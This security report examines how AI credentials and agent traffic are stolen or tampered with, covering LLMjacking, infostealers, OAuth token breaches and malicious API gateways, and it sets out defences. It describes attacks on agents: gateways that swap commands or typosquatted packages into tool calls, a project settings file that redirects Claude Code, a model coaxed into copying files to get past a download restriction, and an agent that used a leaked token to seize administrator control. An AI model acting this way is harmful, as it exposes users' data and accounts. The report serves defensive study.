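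A cloud credential can often read stored files. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in Google's cases, attackers copied private code, searched databases and access logs for more passwords, and took keys from the victims' secret managers, which store credentials. Security guides, including Sysdig's, advise companies to log the prompts and answers that pass through Bedrock so that they can investigate misuse. If the law firm follows this advice and keeps the logs in ordinary cloud storage, anyone with a stolen credential that can read that storage can read the contracts in the logs.

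A stolen credential may also lead to others. In one attack that Sysdig analysed, the thief found a credential in publicly readable storage and used it to gain control of 19 identities in the victim's AWS account. The thief ran models on Bedrock and also rented machines with graphics processors to train models. At another company, the agent that had failed at Perplexity found a customer's access token in the deleted history of a code repository. The token still worked and gave the agent administrator control of that customer's workspace.

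Thieves can also use the models to attack other people. Pogorelec describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a budget and a list of targets, and an AI agent looks for weaknesses in the targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but the security company Bitsight could not verify this. Because the provider's records link the requests to the key's owner, the owner may have to persuade the provider, and perhaps the police, that somebody else made them.

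Finally, the owner may lose the service. A thief who uses up the account's quota leaves nothing for the firm's own contract-review tool.

### Spending caps

A spending cap is the most dependable way to limit the bill, because it works even if nobody notices the theft. Sugue lists spending caps and separate quotas for each model among Google's recommendations. The cap should be close to what the firm normally spends. If the contract-review tool costs $40 a day, a daily cap of $2,000 lets a thief run the bill up to 50 times its normal level.

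With a tight cap, however, once the thief has spent the day's allowance, the provider also refuses the firm's requests, so the contract-review tool stops working until someone replaces the key and raises the limit. A law firm can reasonably accept that interruption, but a hospital that relies on the service might prefer to risk a larger bill.

A thief may also get around a cap. One attacker in Google's cases avoided rate limits by creating short-lived accounts for programs and then deleting them, a method Google calls "burn and rotate", while watching the charges grow on the victim's billing page. A limit on each key or program does little against this. The firm needs a limit on the whole account, and no credential used for inference should be able to change it. A thief with an administrator key, like the one in FortiGuard's case, may be able to remove the cap.

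Rate limits are a weaker form of cap. In CrowdStrike's case, throttling interrupted the burst only after nearly 200,000 requests, and a thief who stays just below the limit can continue for days.

### Narrow permissions

A credential with narrow permissions allows only what its program needs. Amazon offers Bedrock keys that, according to Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, don't work for other AWS services. If the law firm's tool uses one, a thief can't use it to open the folder of contracts in the firm's cloud storage.

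A key that can only run models is still enough for a thief to resell access to them. Narrow permissions therefore protect the firm's files much better than its money. They limit the bill only if they block the expensive models, or block all models because the credential's legitimate use doesn't require any.

Some evidence suggests that the second kind of restriction works. In the 30 days before McCloskey's study, Datadog saw suspicious activity of this type at 12 organisations. According to Antipov, most of the attempts failed when the attacker tried to list the models. In one case the attacker got the list, but Bedrock rejected every call to Anthropic's models because the credential lacked permission.

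The same defence failed in CrowdStrike's case. Bedrock-style access controls initially blocked that attacker too. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials with higher permissions and used the cloud company's administration page to complete the requirements for model access. Limiting a credential's permissions works only if the credential can't be used to gain more. The Bedrock keys have a similar weakness, because creating a long-lived key also creates a user in the AWS account, which AWS doesn't delete when the key expires. Someone with enough access elsewhere in the account could issue an ordinary AWS credential for the leftover user and use it to reach storage and stored secrets.

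A company with several AWS accounts can also use service control policies, which Sysdig recommends, to set central rules that bind even the administrators of each account. If the law firm's website runs in its own account and a policy forbids Bedrock there, a thief with an administrator key for that account can't enable Bedrock. By contrast, Sysdig considers the cloud companies' own approval forms for new models a "speed bump", since the companies usually grant access quickly.

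### Alerts

Unlike a spending cap, a billing alert only sends a message when charges pass a certain amount, and the spending continues until someone acts on it. Cost records also tend to lag behind use by some hours. With a lag of eight hours, all 500,000 calls in Google's case would have gone through before the alert was sent. An alert is still useful against a slow theft, which might otherwise go unnoticed until the monthly invoice.

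Alerts on behaviour can come much sooner. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes a rule that triggers when someone uses a long-lived credential to list the available models and then run one within 15 minutes. This matches the testing that McCloskey describes, and most legitimate programs don't trigger the rule because they use temporary credentials. But the rule misses a thief who goes straight to a familiar model, or one who runs the models with temporary credentials, as the attacker CrowdStrike describes may have done.

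Google and FortiGuard differ on what to do when an account starts using AI for the first time. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. FortiGuard recommends waiting for a second sign, such as a new user or an unfamiliar address, because staff often try new services for good reasons. Google's advice suits a firm with a short list of approved accounts, where any activation elsewhere is suspicious. It would produce too many false alarms in a company where hundreds of developers experiment freely.

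An investigator also needs records. AWS's audit log shows who called a model and when, but the prompts and answers appear only in a separate log that is off by default. The attackers in Sysdig's 2024 case checked whether this log was on, and the proxy program they appeared to be using is designed to reject AWS keys with prompt logging switched on. Turning the log on may therefore put off some resellers, as long as the firm restricts who can read it.

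The decoy credentials in hrbrmstr's experiment also make good alarms. There is no legitimate reason to use one, so an alert almost certainly means that someone has read secret files. The firm can then replace the real keys stored nearby, although a fast thief may already have used them.

### Rotation and revocation

Rotation, which means replacing a key on a schedule whether or not anyone suspects a leak, would have helped many owners. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes an August 2026 retest of 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public since 2022 and had all worked when the company first found them. Of these, 88% still worked, and 768 gave full control of a company's account. The median working key was five years old, and its owner had never replaced it.

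But rotation is far too slow to stop a thief who tests a key within ten seconds. If a firm replaces its keys every 90 days, a stolen one still works for 45 days on average. Short-lived credentials shorten this time a great deal. Trend Micro's *Check for long term API keys* gives a maximum life of 12 hours for Bedrock's short-term keys. At $100,000 a day, a thief could still spend $50,000 in that time, so the firm needs a cap as well. Short lifetimes also achieve little if a long-lived key remains that the thief can use to create new temporary credentials.

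Automatic action by the provider is faster but may be incomplete. When AWS detects a leaked key, it applies a quarantine policy that blocks certain actions. The owner still has to revoke the key because, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, it stays valid and the policy permits many damaging actions.

Revoking the stolen key may not be enough. In FortiGuard's case the attacker had created a separate user, which would still have access after the administrator key was revoked. The owner therefore has to search the audit log for every user, key and model subscription added after the theft, and remove any that the thief created.

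## Theft of access tokens from sessions and connected applications

Most of the law firm's staff sign in to a chat service in a browser, or click "Allow" so that an AI assistant can read their mail, and never see an API key. The service then issues a credential that the browser or assistant presents for them. Anyone who copies this credential can act as that person without knowing the password, and may be able to open mail and files that an ordinary model API key would not give access to.

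### From a login to a token

When a lawyer signs in to a service such as Claude or ChatGPT, the service checks their identity once, perhaps with a phone code as a second factor. It then gives the browser a session cookie, a secret string that the browser attaches to every later request so the lawyer doesn't have to sign in again. The cookie is a bearer credential, like an API key, but it belongs to a person, nobody has to paste it into a file, and it stops working when the session ends.

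Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, explains why a second factor doesn't help once a thief has the session cookie. The service issues the cookie after the user has logged in with a password and phone code, so a thief who loads it into another browser is already logged in and needs neither.

Connected applications get their tokens through OAuth. Suppose the lawyer connects an AI assistant to a Google mailbox. The assistant sends the lawyer to Google's login page, which lists the permissions the assistant is requesting. If the lawyer approves, Google issues an access token, typically valid for about an hour, and often a refresh token, which lasts much longer. The assistant attaches the access token to each request for mail. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to Google and gets a new one, without the lawyer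 being present or supplying a second factor. The assistant never receives the lawyer's Google password, which is the main benefit of OAuth. But as Agarwal points out, the company behind the application stores the tokens on its own server, so the security of the lawyer's mail now also depends on that server.

Some access tokens are random strings that the server looks up in a database. Others are JSON web tokens (JWTs), which contain the user's permissions, usually an expiry time, and a signature that any of the service's machines can check without a lookup. JWTs are faster to check but harder to revoke, because a machine that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires.

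### Browser sessions copied by malware

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and other credentials from a computer and sends them to a criminal. It usually arrives with an unofficial download. In late August 2026 Anthropic emailed Claude users whose sessions infostealers had stolen. Zorz reports that the company named five such programs on Windows, including Vidar and Lumma, and one on a small number of Macs. The company had no reason to think the malware was related to Claude. One user traced the infection to a pirated game.

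According to the notice quoted by Malwarebytes, the thief used the sessions to consume the victims' usage allowance. A thief who hijacks an account with a saved card can also buy extra usage. Anthropic therefore removed saved payment methods as well as signing people out, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. Anthropic also refunded unauthorised charges.

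According to Paubox, Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts were affected or what else the thief did with them. The best available numbers come from Okta, a company that sells login services, which studied a batch of stolen data released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found 561 different Anthropic tokens on 404 of the machines, or about one in 15, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found 2,937 encrypted JWTs, mostly from OpenAI. A thief can't read these but may still be able to use them, because the server only needs to receive the same string again.

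Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens. This conclusion depends on counting Google's tokens, which were on 4,144 machines and give access to all of Google's services, including Gmail. Many of those machines' owners may never have used Gemini. Okta also counted tokens by expiry date without establishing how many still worked, and an unexpired token may have been revoked. The evidence for stolen API keys is stronger, since Okta reports 24 that were still valid, for four AI services.

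Some infostealers now target AI accounts specifically. *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) describes Aokigahara, which targets Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot sessions and was identified by Check Point Research in October. *Пароль більше не потрібен* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that what appears to be the same program sorts stolen data into a folder named "AISessions". Another infostealer, WardenStealer, collects access tokens from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The security company SpyCloud has counted more than 130,000 WardenStealer infections since August, although many of the infected machines may have held no AI credentials.

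The buyer of a stolen session loads it into an "anti-detect" browser, which is built to get stolen session data past security checks. Okta notes that these browsers can route traffic through another machine, so a service that checks for sudden changes in location, such as from London to Jakarta, may not detect one.

For a lawyer, the exposed data is a bigger problem than the lost usage. According to Cyber Security News (2026), someone in control of a Claude account might reach the chat history, uploaded files, and any connected Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar, Slack and GitHub accounts. If the lawyer has asked about the draft agreement, the thief can read the agreement and the advice on it. A stolen API key usually only lets the thief run new inference, unless the service also stores files or conversations under the same account.

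### Tokens held by an outside application

The largest documented theft from a connected application involved Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to other services.

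*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation of the attack. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. They first counted the records in each category, then downloaded them, in one example requesting up to 10,000 support cases at once. On 9 August they also read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

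To get more credentials, the attackers searched the exported records for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases sometimes contain keys because customers paste them into messages when asking for help. Installing a chat window on its website could therefore cause a company to lose access to its cloud account.

On 20 August, 12 days after the attackers' first known use of stolen tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for the Salesforce connection. The attackers didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were valid and came from an application that the customers had approved.

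The same kind of attack worked again in June 2026 against Klue, which sells market intelligence software. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, counts at least five cybersecurity companies among the victims. Their security expertise evidently did little to protect them once their tokens were on another company's server. Klue noticed the intruder on 12 June and publicly described the breach a week later, according to Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*.

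### Tokens held for AI agents

An AI agent that sends mail, edits files or changes code needs an access token for each account it uses. Composio, which manages these connections for agent developers, disclosed a theft on 21 May 2026. Its bulletin (Composio, 2026) lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, 12 for Gmail, and one or a few each for about two dozen other services. Composio says this is 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of about 1.7 million.

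The attackers probably also had access to a cache of 5,241 Composio API keys. In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) adds these to the GitHub connections and describes more than 10,000 customer credentials as stolen. Composio, however, revoked the keys as a precaution and did not confirm that anyone had copied them.

The attackers got in partly by using stolen OAuth tokens for the Gmail accounts of some Composio employees. Some of Composio's internal systems allowed sign-in through an emailed link, so the attackers could request a link, read it in an employee's mailbox and sign in. They took control of an internal AI tool that monitored the connections, and worked from there until they could run their own code on the system where customers' agents carry out actions.

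A stolen chat session mostly exposes what the user has told the chat service, unless the user has connected other accounts. An agent's tokens give direct access to the user's connected accounts. Kapoor notes that a GitHub token may allow its holder to read and change private code, depending on its permissions. One of the leaked tokens belonged to Composio and gave access to its own production code. Composio hasn't said what the attackers read or changed with the tokens. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) says that some of its customers' GitHub tokens were among those stolen, although nobody had broken into Hyperagent's systems.

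### Lifetimes, scopes and revocation

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works. Most of the JWTs in Okta's data lasted between a few minutes and an hour. But programs use refresh tokens to get these short-lived tokens, and malware that can read a short-lived token from a computer can usually read the refresh token too. Websites can mark a cookie so that code in a web page can't read it, but this doesn't stop an infostealer, which reads the browser's files directly.

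Chat sessions can last much longer. According to Anthropic's *Configuring session security settings*, a Claude session by default stays valid as long as the user remains active. A thief's activity may also keep the session valid, since the server can't easily tell the thief from the user. Administrators of Enterprise accounts can set a maximum session length of 1, 7, 14 or 28 days. With a seven-day limit, a session stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average, which is plenty of time to copy a chat history.

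Narrow permission scopes limit what a thief can open with a stolen token. In April 2026 Vercel, a web hosting company, disclosed that attackers had entered its systems through Context AI, a small company whose office suite let AI agents act in users' other accounts. Trend Micro traces the attack to an infostealer infection at Context AI around February. According to Context AI, at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The attackers used the resulting token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel said they took over the employee's account there and went on to reach some internal systems (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed*). If the employee had approved access to only a single folder, or if Vercel had required an administrator to approve new applications, the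 stolen token would have been much less useful to the attackers.

Even a token that can only read mail may open other accounts. Cyber Security News reports that researchers at Zenity Labs showed how an attacker who can read a victim's Gmail could reset the password of an X account or use an emailed login link to enter Claude. Much the same method worked at Composio. An assistant that drafts replies has to read mail, so narrowing its token's scope doesn't remove the risk entirely. A firm can give the assistant a separate mailbox that doesn't receive login links, though this is less convenient.

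Revocation works only if the owner finds every token and the service honours the request. Logging out of all devices ends Claude sessions in browsers, phone apps and desktop programs, but Anthropic describes a separate page for removing Claude Code's tokens. Composio warns that deleting a connection doesn't necessarily cancel the token at the service that issued it. It also could not revoke some connections, which it puts at under 5% of the total. Google, for example, refuses to cancel some tokens that a company's administrator has approved, so the administrator has to remove the application instead.

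Shutting down a server doesn't cancel the tokens that someone has already copied from it. Context AI found the intruder in March and closed the affected systems, but learned only in April that users' tokens had probably been stolen. On an infected laptop, the user has to remove the malware before signing in again because, as Engadget explains, the next login produces a new cookie for the same malware to collect.

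### Tokens bound to a key

All of these thefts depend on the fact that anyone who holds a token can use it. Token binding prevents this by requiring the client to prove that it also has a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9449, defines a widely applicable version.

With DPoP, the client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret. When it asks for an access token, it signs a short statement with the private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. For every request, the client then signs a new statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token. The receiving server checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token. A thief with only the token can't produce this signature.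 A thief who also copies a signed statement can reuse it at most for the same kind of request to the same address, and only for a short time if the server checks its age.

An older standard, RFC 8705, gets a similar result from mutual TLS. The client and server both present certificates, and the authorisation server ties the access token to the client's certificate. This suits connections between company servers but is awkward for browsers. It also needs care where a separate front server decrypts the connection, because that server has to pass the certificate's details to the server that checks the token.

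*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) updates the security advice for OAuth. According to WorkOS's summary, it recommends DPoP or mutual TLS for access tokens. For programs that can't keep a secret, such as phone apps, refresh tokens must be either bound to a key or rotated. Rotation means the server issues a new refresh token each time the program uses the old one, which then stops working.

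Google has added Device Bound Session Credentials to Chrome, which tie a browser session to a key on the user's device. Websites also have to support the feature, which Okta says is still in its early days. If websites adopt it, it would especially hurt the trade in stolen sessions, because the buyers do not have the victim's device.

Binding would not protect an application like Drift if it kept its private keys next to its tokens, because an intruder could copy both. A computer can hold the key in a security chip that never releases it, but malware on the computer may still use the chip to sign requests. The thief then has to work through the infected machine while it is switched on, which is harder to do to thousands of victims at once.

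A cruder measure is to accept requests only from approved network addresses. This can block stolen sessions, according to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026). Composio introduced this restriction after its breach, but valid keys were then rejected for customers whose addresses had changed or who were using a VPN.

### Three thefts at noon

Suppose a thief copies one of three credentials from the law firm's AI assistant at noon on 1 June, and the firm notices at 5 p.m. The first is an access token that was issued at noon and lasts an hour. The second is a refresh token that is valid for 90 days and is neither rotated nor bound. The third is a bound token that also lasts an hour, but the thief doesn't have its private key.

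| Time | One-hour access token | 90-day refresh token | Bound access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:05 p.m. | works | thief exchanges it for an access token | server rejects it |
| 1:05 p.m. | expired | thief gets another access token | expired |
| 5 p.m., firm revokes access | nothing left to revoke | no new access tokens, but the last may work until almost 6 p.m. | nothing left to revoke |
| If nobody notices | access ends at 1 p.m. | access continues until 30 August | thief never gets access |

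The refresh token is the most valuable of the three because it can produce 2,160 one-hour access tokens in a row. Even one access token is enough to do harm, since a program can download thousands of emails in an hour.

Rotation would have exposed the theft much sooner. The thief's exchange at 12:05 cancels the original refresh token. When the real assistant presents that token at 1 p.m., the authorisation server detects the reuse and can cancel the replacement as well, leaving the thief with one last access token. But if the lawyer is on holiday and the assistant is switched off, nobody presents the old token and the thief can continue.

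### Sessions and tokens in a local deployment

A chat program that runs its model on the user's laptop may have no login, in which case there is no session cookie that a thief could copy to open the user's conversations remotely. An infostealer on the laptop can still copy any conversations the program has saved to disk, such as those in LM Studio's log file.

A model server shared by the whole office often has one static API key for everybody. This removes OAuth and refresh tokens, but the key doesn't expire or show which lawyer sent a request, and the firm can't cancel one person's access without giving everyone else a new key. If the firm adds a web page with personal logins, it can end each person's session separately, but malware can copy the session cookies. A stolen cookie is less useful than one for a cloud service if the server accepts connections only from the office network.

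Running an agent locally changes much less, because an agent that answers the lawyer's Gmail needs the same Google tokens wherever its model runs. InternetUA reports that current malware copies programming agents' credential files from predictable folders. A mail agent that stores its tokens in an ordinary file has the same weakness. Okta recommends storing refresh tokens in the operating system's keychain, which makes them harder to collect in bulk.

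When a local agent's tokens are also stored locally, a break-in exposes only those of one user or one firm, instead of thousands. The theft from Context AI's cloud service did not affect its separate on-premises product. Running the model locally does not give this protection if another company stores the tokens. A law firm that ran its own model and connected it to GitHub through Composio would still have had its GitHub token on Composio's servers in May 2026.

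## Interception of readable traffic

Anyone who can read a request to a cloud AI service gets both the prompt and the credential, without infecting a laptop or breaking into another company's server. TLS is meant to prevent this, but it protects only the connection between the client program and the server that answers it.

When the law firm's contract-review tool connects to Anthropic, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement tying a domain name to a public key. The tool checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, that the certificate names the domain it asked for, and that the server has the matching private key. These checks establish which server the tool has reached, but not what that server does with the text after decrypting it.

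In the cases below, text was exposed because the connection was unencrypted, the client didn't check the certificate, the client connected to the wrong server, or a gateway decrypted the traffic by design. None of these cases involved breaking the encryption.

### Missing encryption and unchecked certificates

Soon after DeepSeek's iPhone app topped Apple's download chart in January 2025, NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, found that the app sent some registration and device data over the internet without encryption. The developers had switched off the iPhone's built-in protection against this for the whole app. The readable data included the phone's language and operating system, and an identifier that appeared again in later requests. An observer could combine such details to recognise a user, and an active interceptor could alter the data.

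The app used TLS for prompts, although NowSecure warns that it puts them at risk too. NowSecure's own list of the app's network addresses shows the chat requests going to addresses that begin with "https".

Other AI apps have protected their traffic better. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) describes live tests of 13 apps, most of which sent their data over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. A manual check showed that three apps that had seemed to send readable text also used HTTPS. One app sent names, email addresses and locations to Braze, a company that handles notifications. Encryption protected this data in transit, but Braze received it in readable form.

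Encryption does little against an active interceptor if the client accepts any certificate, because the interceptor can pose as the server. In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 37,349 Android apps for this fault. An AI agent operated each app by tapping and typing while a test server intercepted the traffic and presented certificates that the app should have rejected. One test used a certificate from an authority that the phone didn't trust, and another used a genuine certificate for a different domain. Of the apps tested, 8,374 (22%) were vulnerable, and they had been so for a median of more than 1,300 days.

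Yang and colleagues traced 41% of the faults to third-party code libraries. A common mistake was an empty "trust manager", code that should check the certificate but accepts any certificate. The sample covered apps of all kinds, so the share among AI apps may differ. In an AI app with this fault, whoever controls the café's Wi-Fi could read the prompt and copy the credential.

Local inference servers often don't encrypt their traffic. Programs such as Ollama use plain HTTP by default, which is reasonable when the client and the model are on the same laptop, but not when a law firm opens the program to its whole office.

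### Requests sent to the wrong address

A client sends its requests to whatever address is in its settings. If an attacker changes that address to a domain they own, they can easily get a valid certificate for it, so TLS works normally but protects a connection to the attacker.

Claude Code reads some settings from a file in the project folder, so that a team can share them. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) showed that this file could also change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. An attacker could publish a useful-looking project containing such a file, or slip the file into a proposed change to someone else's project.

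When a developer opened the project, Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder, but it sent several requests before the developer could answer. Each contained the developer's full API key, and some appeared to include file names and descriptions of recent changes to the code.

The key could also give access to the team's files, because Anthropic lets several API keys share a workspace and the files stored in it. Users cannot download files they have uploaded, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to make a copy. The service treated the copy as Claude's output and allowed the download.

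They reported the problem to Anthropic on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. Claude Code now sends no requests until the user agrees to trust the folder. GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected. Donenfeld and Vanunu don't say that the fix stops a project from setting the address, so a developer who clicks "yes" without reading the settings file may still send everything to the attacker.

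A gateway can have the same weakness. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user redirect one of the gateway's requests, along with the gateway's own provider key, to a server of their choice. LiteLLM had a blocklist of dangerous settings, but the list was incomplete and the check ignored settings nested inside other fields. At the law firm, a trainee whose gateway account had a small spending limit could have used this flaw to get the firm's main Anthropic key. LiteLLM had released fixes by 9 August 2026 and published its advisory on 26 August.

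### Gateways that decrypt the traffic

Many companies inspect their staff's encrypted traffic for malware and leaked documents. The IT department first sets each laptop to trust the company's own certificate authority. When a laptop connects to Anthropic, an inspection proxy answers with a certificate for Anthropic's domain that it has just created and signed. The laptop accepts the certificate, and the proxy decrypts the request, reads it and forwards it over a second TLS connection.

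Yang and colleagues used the same method in a third test, adding their own certificate authority to the phone's trusted list. The method works on any app that accepts every authority the device trusts. The lawyer may not know that the proxy exists, and an intruder who stole the proxy's signing key could impersonate any website to the firm's laptops.

The user of a routing service chooses the gateway and enters its address in the client. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway picks one of its own provider accounts for each request and records how much the customer used. Some customers use these services to reach models that aren't sold in their country.

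The gateway can change the text as well as copy it. This is especially dangerous with AI agents, because the model's answer may include tool calls, which are structured instructions that the agent carries out on the user's computer, such as running a command or changing a file. A malicious gateway can replace the web address in an installation command with one the attacker controls. It can also change "pip install requests", which installs a popular Python package, to "pip install reqeusts", which installs whatever the attacker has published under the misspelt name. The agent receives only the altered command, so it cannot compare it with the original.

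A request may also pass through several gateways. In one example from *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a developer buys access from a seller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The seller buys it from a larger reseller, which uses the routing service OpenRouter to send the request to the company hosting the model. All four can read the request, but the developer chose only the first and can't see the others.

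### Tests of 428 gateways

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether gateways abuse this position. They bought access to 28 gateways from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collected 400 free gateways from public communities.

For *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues opened an account at each gateway and connected a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a malicious command can reach. The agent's tasks involved running commands, installing packages and changing files. It carried out every tool call the gateway returned, while monitoring software checked for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second AI agent reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a gateway as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or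 package with one that an attacker controlled.

They also sent bait through the gateways, including AWS credentials whose use they could detect and the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

| Result | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 of the 8 |
| Bait AWS credential used afterwards | 0 | 17 |
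| Bait Ethereum stolen | 0 | 1 |

One of the two evasive gateways did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking the user, a setting often called YOLO mode. A firm that tested either gateway with 20 ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong. The count of nine is therefore a minimum, since other gateways may have had triggers that the tests didn't set off.

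The 18 cases of credential abuse are harder to attribute. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) notes that a credential may have leaked from another gateway further along the chain or from a compromised server. The bait credentials show that sending a credential through these services is dangerous, but they do not prove that all 18 operators stole credentials.

An honest operator can also expose its customers. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups where gateway operators meet. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million text tokens, and the researchers, who owned the account, could see the contents of more than seven coding sessions.

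Researchers set up decoy gateways with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 other network addresses. Other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys processed about 2 billion text tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. The users probably didn't know about the decoys, because customers can't see where a gateway forwards their requests.

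### What agents do with an altered command

Liu and colleagues measured what gateways do, but an altered command causes harm only if the agent runs it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode would run such commands. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised packages. They tried each call on three real programming tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per setup.

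To isolate the gateway's effect, the researchers recorded the model's normal answers and replayed them, inserting one malicious call at a random point. The crudest version replaced the whole answer. More careful versions added the call to a genuine answer or rewrote the explanation to make the call seem to belong.

None of the four agents blocked any malicious calls in the modes tested, including some that were supposed to be restrictive. Claude Code's planning mode, for example, instructs the model not to change anything, but the gateway inserts the malicious call after the model has answered. Several agents can also send risky commands to a model for review, but those review requests went through the same gateway.

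The user might not notice from the results. With Claude Code and four models, the share of tasks completed fell by 1 to 7 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues' results show that an unattended agent has little protection of its own. They don't show that a careful person would miss the malicious command, because the study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which the user approves each action.

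Both research groups also tested an allowlist as an extra defence, which blocks commands that use unfamiliar web domains or packages. Liu and colleagues also tried a program that flags unusual commands, and Fu and colleagues tried having each command reviewed by a second model, which they reached through a direct connection to its provider.

| Defence | Study | Malicious calls caught | Mistakes |
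|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Liu and colleagues | 100%, but none once the attacker adapted | blocked 1% of harmless commands |
| Flagging unusual commands | Liu and colleagues | 89% of simple changes, about 50% of evasive ones | flagged 6.7% of harmless commands |
| Allowlist | Fu and colleagues | 31–44% | 30–44% of blocked calls were harmless |
| Review by a second model | Fu and colleagues | 39–64% | 9–53% of blocked calls were harmless |

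The two allowlist results differ mainly because the attacks differ. Liu and colleagues used downloads from unlisted domains and installations of unlisted packages, which an allowlist catches. Many of Fu and colleagues' attacks, such as adding a bug to a file, involve neither. The system also never had the reviewing models check edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 attacks.

### Tests of 20 relays with current models

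*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,332 answers to requests for code and setup instructions in a more recent test and confirmed no injections of malicious code. The answers came from 20 gateways that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, ten of them at a discount, and were collected in two rounds 11 to 18 days apart. All 20 gateways had English websites and accepted credit cards or PayPal.

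This doesn't contradict the earlier study. Nine in 428 is about 2%, and if 2% of gateways inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also sent single requests without credentials and never ran the returned commands, so their tests would not have triggered a gateway that attacks only unattended agents.

The researchers also compared each gateway's answers with those from the official service, using questions that the official model usually gets right and cheaper models often get wrong. In the first round, seven of the ten discounted gateways gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten others, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, requests for Claude Opus 5 got correct answers 41% of the time through the gateway and 100% of the time directly.

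The gateway may have substituted a cheaper model, but hidden instructions or different settings could also explain the errors. The cause hardly matters to the lawyer if the answer about the contract is wrong. Testing a gateway once before signing up isn't enough, because seven of the 35 gateway and model combinations tested twice changed category between rounds.

Five gateways also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input text tokens than the official service did for the same request. Two of them counted 4,416 tokens for a question that OpenAI counted as 36. The gateways may be adding hidden instructions to every prompt, or they may be inflating the count. Account balances showed that at least one gateway charged for the extra tokens.

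Finally, four gateways returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one gateway, and all named a dummy tool. None appeared in the second round. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gateways had added the calls or the models had ignored the instruction, but the official services never returned any.

### Established gateways

The 2% rate from Liu and colleagues shouldn't be applied to an established routing service or a company's own gateway. They sampled marketplaces and free lists, where bad operators are most likely, and left out private company gateways. The figure for paid services is also very uncertain, because even in a random sample, one malicious gateway in 28 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

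A reputable gateway has the same technical access to traffic as an anonymous seller, so the customer relies on the company's reputation, its contract and the possibility of suing it. *The Cost of Proxies* recommends a named company with a privacy policy and security documentation over an anonymous seller, which is sensible but does not remove that access.

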